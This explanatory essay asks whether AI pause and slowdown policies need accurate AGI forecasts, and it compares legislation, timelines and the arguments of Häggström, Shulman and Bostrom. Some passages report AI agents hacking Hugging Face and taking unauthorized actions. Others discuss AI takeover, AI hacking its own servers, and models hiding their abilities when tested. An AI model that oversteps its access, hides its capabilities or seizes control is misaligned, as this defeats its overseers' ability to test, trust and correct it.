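# Does policy on slowing or pausing AI need accurate forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive?

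## What is forecast and what is decided

Under proposals to slow or pause artificial intelligence (AI), governments and companies would hold back systems that nobody has built yet. A legislator considering such a proposal may well ask when those systems will arrive. Nobody can name the year, and professional AI forecasters disagree by decades. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the policy. A law that makes companies report their test results requires different knowledge about the future than a treaty that halts development worldwide, though public debate often treats the two as one choice.

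Washington may soon have to decide whether to pause advanced AI. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence has sat in a Senate committee since September 2026, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control Congress (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026). On 6 December Senator Elissa Slotkin called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models (Popli, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, would back a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026).

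### What a timeline forecasts

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or impact, and much of the disagreement between timelines comes from using different levels. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on the world. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses it for AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the global rate of technological progress. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond the best humans at nearly everything. A system could meet the definition of AGI years before civilisation changes. Superintelligence might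 come much later still, or very soon after AGI if AI systems take over the research that makes the next systems more capable, which is called recursive self-improvement.

The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of such a gap is real, because a capability's effects come later than the capability itself. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it spreads into products and workplaces and when it affects productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist and economists when it will have effects, so a computer scientist who predicts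 AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. Productivity across US manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity, but software spreads faster, so that delay is a poor guide to how long AI's effects will take. A decision about a pause depends mostly on when a capability first exists, because a dangerous capability can do harm before anyone sells it.

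Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it from below and sensibly rope themselves together before they reach it, but once inside they cannot agree on when they entered. AI policy has now reached that point. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar announced their bill the same day, but their documents describe its threshold differently. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says the ban covers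 systems that "surpass human intelligence". If matching people is enough, the ban covers AGI and, on Brockman's view of Astra, might cover a model that is already out. If a system has to surpass people, AI will reach the threshold later. A legislator who asks when AI will reach the bill's threshold would therefore need a separate timeline for each reading.

The choice of definition also changes what people recommend. Sarma and colleagues report that participants in 2024 wargames proposed very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

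*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has even odds of completing a job that takes an expert ten hours, though the model may finish much sooner. The horizon also depends on the type of work. METR measures mostly software tasks, and METR (2026) put horizons for operating a computer by sight 40 to 100 times lower. Because a time horizon is a task length rather than a date, forecasters who extend the trend into the future must also assume how long a horizon, on which tasks, would amount to dangerous AI before they can predict when it will arrive.

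### How to read a forecast

Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, so a proper timeline spreads probability over many years. Here is an invented timeline, made at the end of 2026, for some agreed level of AI.

| Arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 10% | 35% |
| 2030 | 8% | 43% |
| 2031 | 7% | 50% |
| 2032–2036 | 20% | 70% |
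| 2037–2051 | 20% | 90% |
| After 2051, or never | 10% | |

The most likely single year is 2028, but this forecaster sees a 25% chance that the AI will have arrived by the end of that year. The median is the end of 2031, meaning that arrival is as likely before that date as after it. The median is later than the most likely year because the distant years, though each is unlikely, add up. The 80% interval runs 24 years, from the end of 2027 to the end of 2051, with a 10% chance of arrival before it and a 10% chance after.

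If asked for a single year, the forecaster could honestly answer 2028 or 2031, but either answer would mislead. Ord argues that almost everyone hears "four years" as "between three and five", and that people dismiss a forecaster once the named year passes without the event. He imagines a smart policymaker who studies a distribution of this shape and concludes that the forecaster has no idea when advanced AI will arrive. Ord thinks this is a pretty good summary, though it understates how much information the distribution contains. The invented forecast is nearly useless for predicting the exact year, but its one-in-four chance of advanced AI by the end of 2028 is a definite claim that a legislator can use.

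### What a legislator can decide

At least five decisions are called "slowing AI" or come up in the debate about it. They differ in who makes them, how hard they are to undo, and their lead time, which is the time between starting work on a policy and the policy taking effect.

Reporting and testing rules require companies to check their models for dangerous abilities and disclose what they find. States, national parliaments and the European Union can all pass them. California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, was introduced in January 2025 and took effect about a year later. The EU's AI Act entered into force more than three years after it was proposed, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year after that. A legislature can amend or repeal such rules, and if advanced AI turns out to be far away, the main loss is some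 compliance work. Reporting and testing rules also have the best political prospects. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), the governance expert Nuala O'Connor sees support in both parties for safety requirements, possibly including independent testing.

A slowdown limits how fast capabilities advance but stops short of a halt. Amodei, who called for one in September, wrote that progress "will still seem fast" in an essay that Gibson reprinted in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). The companies prefer the word "pacing", which Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes as the milder term, though some authors count a full pause as a form of pacing. Companies could agree on a slowdown among themselves, or a government could impose one by rationing computing power. The AI Futures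 Project, a forecasting group, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that US companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which would leave little for building stronger models. The group believes that Washington could start pacing with little setup time, although some versions may need Congress, and that preparation would make the policy cheaper and more effective. A regulator can raise or lower the percentages, so a slowdown is easy to undo gradually.

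A pause is a halt to training or developing more capable AI, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. When one company pauses, its executives make the decision and can act within days. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August 2026, after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic stopped some of its own training for several weeks after other incidents, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Neither company needed anyone's permission to start again. By 1 September Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across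 the frontier".

A national pause takes longer to introduce, at least if it needs legislation. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers are more willing to regulate but that the process may be slow. The pause that Sanders and Casar propose would last until a new federal regulator is running and has set up rules and model reviews, so its length would depend on how fast officials can do this. Congress could end the pause sooner by passing another law, and foreign competition would add pressure to do so. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted alone, which puts a practical limit on how long such a pause could last.

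An international pause removes much of that limit. The same group thinks an agreement could gain years and potentially decades, but at least two governments have to accept it and find ways to check on each other. Putting one in place would probably take years. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force four years after the first signatures, which followed more than a decade of negotiation. The United States and China are still at the talking stage on AI. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue, with a further round in November, and to set up a communication channel, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). Experts had thought a slowdown deal unlikely, as Forlini reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Any government can leave an agreement, but if the agreement dissolves, computing power that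 countries kept out of AI development during the pause could drive a very fast advance.

A pause with an end condition ends when somebody meets the condition, but a permanent ban has no such condition. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. The ban is in the same bill as their pause, so Congress could enact both in one vote. A worldwide ban would need treaties. A later Congress could repeal the US ban like any other statute, but only if the ban's opponents assembled a majority.

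### A date, a probability or a possibility

Some of these policies do need a date. In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called for a pause of at least six months, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Anyone who expects only one such pause, and wants it to fall just before dangerous systems appear, has to know roughly when they will appear. An 80% interval of 24 years is too wide to time a six-month pause. Something observable, such as a test result, would have to trigger the pause instead.

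More often it is enough to know the probability that the AI arrives before some deadline, which usually depends on how long the policy takes to bring in. On the invented forecast, a policy started at the end of 2026 has a 10% chance of coming too late if it takes one year to bring in, 25% if it takes two, and 50% if it takes five. Suppose a second forecaster agrees with every figure up to 2028 but puts the median at 2036. The two medians are five years apart, but both forecasts give the two-year policy a 25% chance of coming too late. Whether that chance is high enough to act on depends on how much harm would come from acting too early or too late, which a timeline forecast does not measure. But the legislator cannot plan only for the outcomes that are convenient. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries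 on as if it will not because the experts find that credible too.

Sanders argues from the mere possibility that dangerous AI will come soon. In his Senate speech of 2 December, he granted that the experts' fears might be misplaced and said he would "rather be safe than sorry", as Giella reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). But no legislature can prevent every possible disaster, so it still needs a rough estimate of whether this one is likely enough to justify the burden of preventing it. The estimate can be very rough for policies that impose little burden, such as reporting rules. It matters more for a national pause, which would impose a heavy burden from the first day. A ban on superintelligence is unusual because it imposes little burden until somebody can build the technology. The argument over such a ban is mainly about whether people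 should ever build superintelligence, and the date affects only how urgently they need to settle that.

People who accept that no precise date is available still disagree about what to do, and they take four main positions. Some would restrict AI now, because dangerous systems may arrive before anyone can predict the year or get a law into force. Some would save a pause for the critical period, when AI is close to the dangerous level and each month of delay is most valuable. Others would set up the legal powers, auditors and agreements now, and restrict AI when tests or incidents reveal warning signs. And some would learn more before restricting AI, because they think rules made before anyone understands the risks are likely to be the wrong ones.

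## The case for restricting AI now without a date

Campaigners who want to restrict AI immediately usually admit that they cannot say when dangerous systems will arrive, but argue that governments should act anyway. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it can be easy to predict that a technology is coming but hard to predict exactly when. Their example is the physicist Leo Szilard, the first person to predict nuclear chain reactions correctly. He wrote a letter in 1939 to warn the United States about nuclear weapons, but he could not have added that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the date would have been very valuable, but conclude that people must be able to "act from a position of uncertainty"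 or they will not act at all.

Szilard's letter is a good precedent for acting without a date, but a weaker one for restricting AI without a date, because he was asking for much less than a pause. The letter, which Albert Einstein signed, urged President Roosevelt to secure supplies of uranium and speed up research. If the bomb had turned out to be fifty years away, the government would have lost little by taking those first steps. Society would lose far more by halting AI development fifty years too early.

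Geoffrey Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, applies similar reasoning to the danger itself in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. He believes there is about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone. He uses this imprecise figure to convey that several basic disputes about AI's future and safety are still open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, so he concludes that the time to pause is now. He does have a rough timeline, though, and thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome.

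Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in April 2025 that new forecasts rarely bear on a strong policy, and that a plan disrupted by every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. She had seen people give up projects that might do the most good in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. They behaved as if work finished after the median arrival date would be worthless. On the invented timeline above, with its median at the end of 2031, a project that produces results at the end of 2032 would still be in time in nearly half of cases. Elmore thinks a pause makes sense on a wide range of timelines, because the case for it does not depend on exactly how capable AI has become.

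### The car in the fog

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, makes the argument with an analogy. A driver is doing 90 km/h somewhere near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that she can hardly see, and she has no idea where the edge is. In his post *Revisiting the fog metaphor*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Häggström wrote that Amodei's slowdown is like dropping to about 50 km/h when the driver needs to stop. After Amodei published more details, Häggström decided that 85 km/h would have been a fairer comparison. He quotes the passage about the car in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), and had already used the fog and the precipice in an April 2026 talk, posted as *The fog is thick*.

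Driving slowly in fog is safe if the driver can stop within the distance she can see. In Häggström's analogy she can see almost nothing, so slowing to 50 km/h only slightly delays her going over the edge. The braking distance represents a policy's lead time, and the visibility represents how early people can recognise a dangerous system. Someone who believes that tests will reveal the danger well before it becomes uncontrollable can accept the analogy and still prefer slowing down to stopping.

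The image also makes stopping look like a small sacrifice, since a driver who parks loses only some time. Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) discusses what stopping would sacrifice more directly. In it, a taxi driver offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström acknowledges that the comparison with AI is imperfect, because nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, a new model might do far more good than saving five minutes, and eight billion lives are at stake instead of four. He thinks these differences, taken together, strengthen the case for restraint.

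That conclusion depends on what people would gain from continuing to develop AI. If AI would soon cure major diseases, people may die because development stopped. A company or country that stops alone may also be overtaken by a rival, which is why Amodei wants the longer waiting periods he proposes to bind Anthropic's competitors too. Häggström answers that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever the others do. But a catastrophe caused by a rival would also harm those who had stopped, so stopping alone helps only if it slows the leading developers or persuades others to stop.

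### Four premises

Put as a series of steps, the argument runs:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction.
2. It may come soon.
3. Nobody will know the date early enough to wait for it.
4. A restriction that starts now works whenever the AI would otherwise have come.

The argument that governments should restrict AI now relies on the claim that advanced AI may come soon. That claim is easy to overlook because it sounds modest. But Häggström, who sets out the general case for AI risk as a list of claims, regards the one about timing as "much more open to reasonable debate" than the claim that vastly superhuman AI is possible at all.

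Like Sanders's "safe than sorry" argument, this one depends on a probability of early arrival that is high enough to matter, which is itself a forecast. A mere possibility is not enough. Häggström points out that even crossing the street carries some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and people rightly cross anyway.

The forecast can be very rough if the danger is great. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would not consider a chance of extinction below 2% a good enough reason to halt AI development, because AI might save humanity from other threats. Aaronson calls this limit his "Faust parameter". Suppose a legislator applies the 2% limit to the next few years, and thinks that dangerous AI, if it arrived in that time, would have a 50% chance of causing extinction. She should then want to act once the chance of arrival in those years exceeds 4%, because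 half of 4% is 2%. A colleague who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would want to act once the chance of arrival exceeded 20%. Another who puts it at 1% would never reach the limit, even if arrival were certain.

These figures only illustrate the reasoning. Aaronson's limit applies to halting AI development, and a delay of a few years gives up fewer of AI's benefits, so a legislator might reasonably act on a smaller risk. She would also have to allow for the chance that the pause fails. In this example, she needs to know whether the chance of arrival in the next few years is nearer to 1% or 20%, but not whether the median arrival date is 2031 or 2036.

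People who argue for stopping without a date cite forecasts when they can. In November 2026 METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, used reactions to the report to argue for pulling the emergency brakes almost immediately. He quoted Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and sees about a one-in-three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year. The legislator with the 4% limit would still act if the true chance were an eighth of that, but the colleague who needs 20% would change her mind if it were half.

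### Would the argument have justified a pause in 2005?

A good way to test an argument for acting without a date is to apply it to an earlier year, such as 2005. Nobody knew then when dangerous AI would arrive, and nobody could prove that it was far away. The danger was also known, since Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had written in 1951 that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". If being unable to rule out early arrival were enough to justify a halt, governments should have halted AI research in 2005.

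Hardly anyone called for restricting AI in 2005, including those who now want a halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, was then working on how to make advanced AI safe. MIRI now calls for a global moratorium on superintelligence, and it opens its case by noting that recent advances have "dramatically shortened estimates" of when superintelligence will arrive. Häggström (2026), in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, recalls that for most of the time since Turing, such a breakthrough seemed too distant to be plausible.

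Häggström's own view of a halt changed as his forecasts did. He once thought that the transition to advanced AI was probably at least decades away, but his timelines began to shrink in about 2019, and by early 2023 he took seriously the idea that it might be only years away. His 2021 book had advised readers to drop the idea of halting AI, and Häggström (2023) called that passage misguided. He had argued in 2021 that the incentives to develop AI were too strong for a halt to be realistic, so shorter timelines may not be the only reason he changed his mind. But he did not begin to treat a halt as urgent until he thought that dangerous AI might be near.

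The case for a pause was weaker in 2005. A forecaster at the time might have given dangerous AI a 1% chance of arriving within ten years. Even with a 50% chance of extinction on arrival, the risk would have been 0.5%, well below Aaronson's 4% limit. A pause would also have been hard to design. Nobody knew which kind of research would lead to powerful AI, so a law would have had to cover ordinary university research. Today a regulator can watch a handful of companies with enormous data centres.

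A pause in 2005 would have given safety researchers two more decades, but without any modern AI system to study, and everyone else would have gone without the benefits of such systems. Most people who want a pause now can more easily admit that their case depends on a forecast than defend a pause in 2005. That forecast only needs to be good enough to distinguish 2026 from 2005, which takes far less precision than predicting the year advanced AI will arrive.

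### Whether anyone will know in time

Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a strong chance that nobody will know when smarter-than-human AI is coming until it is too late for an international response. They recall a 1903 New York Times article that put the flying machine one to ten million years away, about two months before the Wright brothers flew. Other forecasts have been too early. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. These mistakes show that confident dates are unreliable, but they don't show that smarter-than-human AI is near.

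Danger may build up gradually, which is another reason to expect no clear warning. Häggström quotes a parody by the blogger Scott Alexander in which the oil company ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change "starts to be a real threat". An environmentalist wonders whether there is a single, easily noticed point when that happens, and whether the company would ever admit that it had come. The same questions apply to AI companies that promise to stop when their models become dangerous, and these companies have the same motive to delay admitting it.

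How early a warning has to come depends on the policy. METR's report on Anthropic was a kind of warning, since it led experts to shorten their timelines before anyone had built superintelligence. If superintelligence is a year away, a company still has time to stop training and Congress might have time to pass a law, but a treaty would probably come too late. The arguments of Irving and of Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore most convincing for international agreements, which have to start years before anyone could be sure they are necessary.

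### Whether a better forecast would still help

A critic who replied to Elmore's post agreed that people plan too much around a single median year, but argued that narrower error bars would still be incredibly useful. They would help people judge whether the current US administration, which leaves office in January 2029, will make the most important decisions about AI, and this should shape the political strategy of campaigners such as PauseAI. If those decisions are close, donors have more reason to spend now, and a student may do better to start work than to go to graduate school. A forecast would also help researchers judge whether the most powerful models will resemble today's, and therefore whether safety research on today's models will still apply.

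The critic added that data-based forecasts had already brought AI risk to governments' attention. Elmore answered that the existing evidence was more than enough to teach the public, and that elites would listen more readily once the public was worried. In her view, timelines cause panic and lead people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence. Another participant agreed with her on policy, arguing that the necessary policies are the same whether mass unemployment or an existential threat is five years away or seven, even if the politics differ.

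Elmore and her critic were largely discussing different decisions. The critic's examples concern how to spend money, careers and campaigning effort. A better forecast could clearly improve those choices, but none of the examples shows that a legislator needs a narrower forecast before deciding whether to support a pause. The critic has the stronger case on persuasion. Elmore's starting point in 2025 was that the risk had been too high and too close for at least two years, and "too close" is a judgement about timing. A forecast with its evidence laid out is one of the few things that could convince a legislator who does not share that judgement.

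### Whether a pause works at any date, and what would end it

Whether a pause with a fixed end works depends on when dangerous AI would have arrived. *Anticipating AI* notes that scientists and industry leaders called for a six-month pause in March 2023. It would have ended that autumn, long before the models that caused this year's alarms.

Repeated short delays have a similar weakness. They would postpone dangerous AI by a limited amount, and be useful only if people did something with the time. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into stronger AI. If six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control, as Häggström supposes, these waits would add up to 84 days. Amodei would also like a compulsory waiting period for all companies, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.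 On the same assumption, that would add up to about 12 to 18 months.

An open-ended pause avoids this problem if every country keeps to it. A pause in the United States alone does not, because China would catch up in about a year by the AI Futures Project's estimate. If a country can stop for only one year, the choice of year matters a great deal, and some supporters of a pause worry that stopping too early would ruin the chance to stop later. The claim that a restriction works at any date therefore applies mainly to an international pause without a fixed end.

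The most committed advocates want a pause with no fixed end date. MIRI asks for a moratorium "as soon as we can, for as long as necessary", and Elmore for an indefinite pause until it is safe to proceed. Neither phrase defines what a regulator should count as safe. Häggström would require developers to show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they deploy it. But he argues that today's safety tests cannot show this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a model that recognises a test can hide its abilities. If he is right, developers could not end the pause by passing better versions of the same tests. They would need a reliable way to give AI the goals that people intend, which he says nobody knows how to do.

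The end condition would also have to cover the combined risk from successive models. Häggström warns that the risks add up if each new model is allowed to carry a 2% risk of extinction. The chance of surviving every release would then fall below one half at the 35th.

A legislator can begin the pause without knowing when dangerous AI would arrive, but to estimate the pause's downsides she needs some idea of how long it will take to make AI safe. Nobody has a precise forecast of that either. A pause that lasts "as long as necessary" could last three years or fifty, and those are very different policies.

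Experts may still disagree about safety when someone proposes to restart development, so the law needs a default. A legislator who fears extinction most would keep the pause in place until a regulator is satisfied that the next models are safe, which fits MIRI's wording. One who fears an endless pause would let it lapse every few years unless Congress votes to renew it.

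## The case for saving a pause for the critical period

Some people who fear advanced AI as much as the campaigners do still oppose an immediate pause. They expect governments or companies to manage only a short one, perhaps a few months or a couple of years, and they want it to happen when it would improve safety the most. Their main arguments depend little on an accurate timeline, although they might seem to need one more than anyone else in this debate.

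### What a late pause could achieve

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of how superhuman AI might develop, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he supported the 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But he did not sign the open letter asking for a six-month pause, because he thinks the big question about any pause is what happens during it.

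Shulman expects progress to speed up enormously once AI can automate the research that improves AI. By then AI might also be capable of taking control from people or undermining nuclear deterrence, and a model might hack the servers it runs on. Developers who would otherwise have two months to make such a system safe would benefit greatly from having six months or two years. A six-month pause in 2023 would have achieved much less, because the models were weaker and improving more slowly.

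He also thinks that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, could use up the chance of a later one. If only the companies most worried about extinction stopped, the least worried would gain influence. If only the United States and its allies stopped, other countries would narrow the gap, and the leader would have less time to spend on safety at the dangerous stage. He expects much more political will for a pause once there is clear evidence of what AI can do.

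His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, argued that for any given level of public concern, campaigners should ask for the measures that add the most safety and annoy their opponents the least. A six-month moratorium, he said, infuriates people who want AI's benefits soon and does little for people who fear AI. Shulman agreed. He would rather ask policymakers for intense work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and for the power to stop companies cutting corners in a race.

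Shulman makes an exception for a binding international agreement that all the great powers support. The global moratorium that MIRI wants is therefore closer to this exception than to the pause he rejects. The best outcome he can imagine is a deal that regulates the pace of progress when AI is close to fully automating AI research. He also welcomes rules that make companies report on the powerful models they train, because such rules barely slow progress and leave governments free to pause later.

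### A two-year pause, but only if progress is fast

In an online debate about pausing, one commenter put the chance that AI systems would seize power against their developers' intentions at about 30%, and thought that a well-timed two-year pause would cut this risk by a half or perhaps a third. The pause would start at about the point when AI could do all the work that safety research requires. Developers would stop raising the general ability of their models, but people could keep using the existing ones, and companies might still make them cheaper or faster.

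The estimate is based on how little time developers might otherwise have, since AI could go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them in less than a year. The commenter supposed that developers would then have a few months to prepare and would spend perhaps 7% of their effort on safety. With two more years and 70% of the effort, researchers would have about ten times as long and could do ten times as much safety work each month. The commenter inferred that this extra work would reduce the risk considerably, but nobody has measured how risk falls as safety work increases.

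A two-year pause could be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk of takeover much less than the commenter expected. The commenter treated an AI takeover as roughly as bad as the death of 60% of humanity, and each year of delay as equivalent to the death of 0.5%. A 30% chance of takeover is then equivalent to losing 18% of humanity. Cutting that chance by a third, the commenter's lower estimate, would save the equivalent of 6%, and a two-year pause would lose the equivalent of 1%. A fifth of that reduction would still save 1.2%, more than the pause would lose.

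An opponent in the same debate put the chance that AI directly causes extinction within 30 years at about 4%, and doubted that a one-year pause would reduce it much. The opponent argued that safety researchers learn by watching people use AI in the real world, and that a pause would interrupt this. The commenter replied that very fast progress would interrupt it too, because people would have only a few months' experience with one generation of AI before they had to trust the next.

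The commenter wanted developers to slow down only enough to make the step from human-level AI researchers to vastly superhuman AI last at least two and a half years. If that step looked likely to take that long anyway, nobody would need to slow down. Somebody would still have to forecast how fast AI was about to improve, but they could do so at the time, by measuring how much AI was already speeding up research. The policy would not require a forecast in 2026 of when that step would begin.

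### Bostrom's calculation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out how long it would be worth waiting to launch a superintelligence. He compares developing one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime.

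He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person would live another 40 years without it. With it, he assumes that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and so would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everybody, people would live an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years. This is more than 40 years as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

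The 97% figure depends on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting, so it does not show that anyone should accept a 97% risk if safety work could reduce it first.

Bostrom then adds that option. His model has four inputs:

- the death rate before the launch, which is 1/40, or 2.5% a year
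- the death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400
- the risk that a launch today would kill everybody
- the percentage by which safety work reduces this risk each year

Suppose the risk is 50% today and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by five percentage points. About 2.5% of people die that year, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting is clearly better. Each further year brings a smaller gain, because it removes a tenth of a smaller risk. After 9.4 years the risk is about 19%, and another year would reduce it by slightly less than two points. The deaths during that year would cancel out the gain, so this is the best time to launch.

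In general, the best wait in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk today, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after the launch. The continuous rate of safety progress, r, is about 0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth each year. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best.

These are some of the waits that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives:

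| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk starts at 50%, a long wait makes sense only when safety progress is moderate. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the first year of waiting removes half a percentage point while 2.5% of people die, so waiting isn't worth it. If it falls by 90% a year, it drops to about 1% within 20 months, and waiting longer would reduce it very little.

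None of the four inputs is an arrival date. In this version of the model, people can launch superintelligence whenever they choose and must decide only how long to wait. A legislator who used it would need to know how dangerous a launch would be and how quickly safety research was reducing the danger. Both are at least as hard to estimate as a date, and the answer is very sensitive to them. If the risk starts at 50%, raising the rate of safety progress from 1% to 10% a year changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting more than nine years. The answer also depends on how much people care about the distant future. If they value each later year of life 3% less than the year before, the best wait with the same 50% risk and 1% progress rises from zero to 29 years.

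### Pausing once the system exists

A later version of the model, in which AGI may still be some years away, does include an arrival date. Bostrom assumes that safety research will progress fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In one set of scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 5% a year before AGI, 70% a year for the first few months afterwards, 25% a year for the year after that, and more slowly from then on.

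If the starting risk is 50%, the best plan in these scenarios is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists, whether AGI is available now or is five or ten years away. If it is twenty years away, the best pause is 11 months. The date matters more when the starting risk is 80%. The best pause is then 6.3 years if AGI already exists but 1.3 years if it is ten years away, because a decade of safety work would have removed much of the risk.

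Bostrom's motto for this plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that we should move quickly towards AGI, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He goes further than Shulman, who argues only against stopping too early. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, people do best by reaching AGI sooner than they otherwise would, because they can then start the most productive safety research earlier. This advice depends on that research going quickly once the system exists, since otherwise hurrying brings the danger closer without reducing it.

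He also considers what to do when nobody knows how dangerous the system is but safety tests give some indication. In this version, a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each test. The tests can therefore expose a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, instead of fixing the delay in advance. This works only if developers are willing to let the results change their plans.

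### Who counts

Bostrom's model counts only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations has much more to lose from extinction and should be willing to wait longer. Bostrom acknowledges this and cites his own 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays could be best from that point of view if they made extinction less likely.

Giving even a little weight to future generations changes the results. One reader who replied to Bostrom reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, such people would wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and launch at a risk of about 6% instead of 19%.

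Other readers objected that the model leaves out some outcomes. Medicine might greatly extend lives without superintelligence, in which case people would lose less by waiting. Bostrom works out how this would affect the best delay, but does not estimate how likely it is. Superintelligence could also lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls it. Both possibilities favour a longer wait. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and the sensitivity of his figures is a good reason to agree. The model is more useful for showing that the best length of a pause depends mainly on how fast the risk is falling.

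### Whether an early pause uses up the will for a later one

Shulman's argument would be much weaker if an early pause made a later one easier. A country that pauses alone uses up some of its lead over its rivals, but it may not use up political will in the same way, since people can become more willing to do something after they have done it once.

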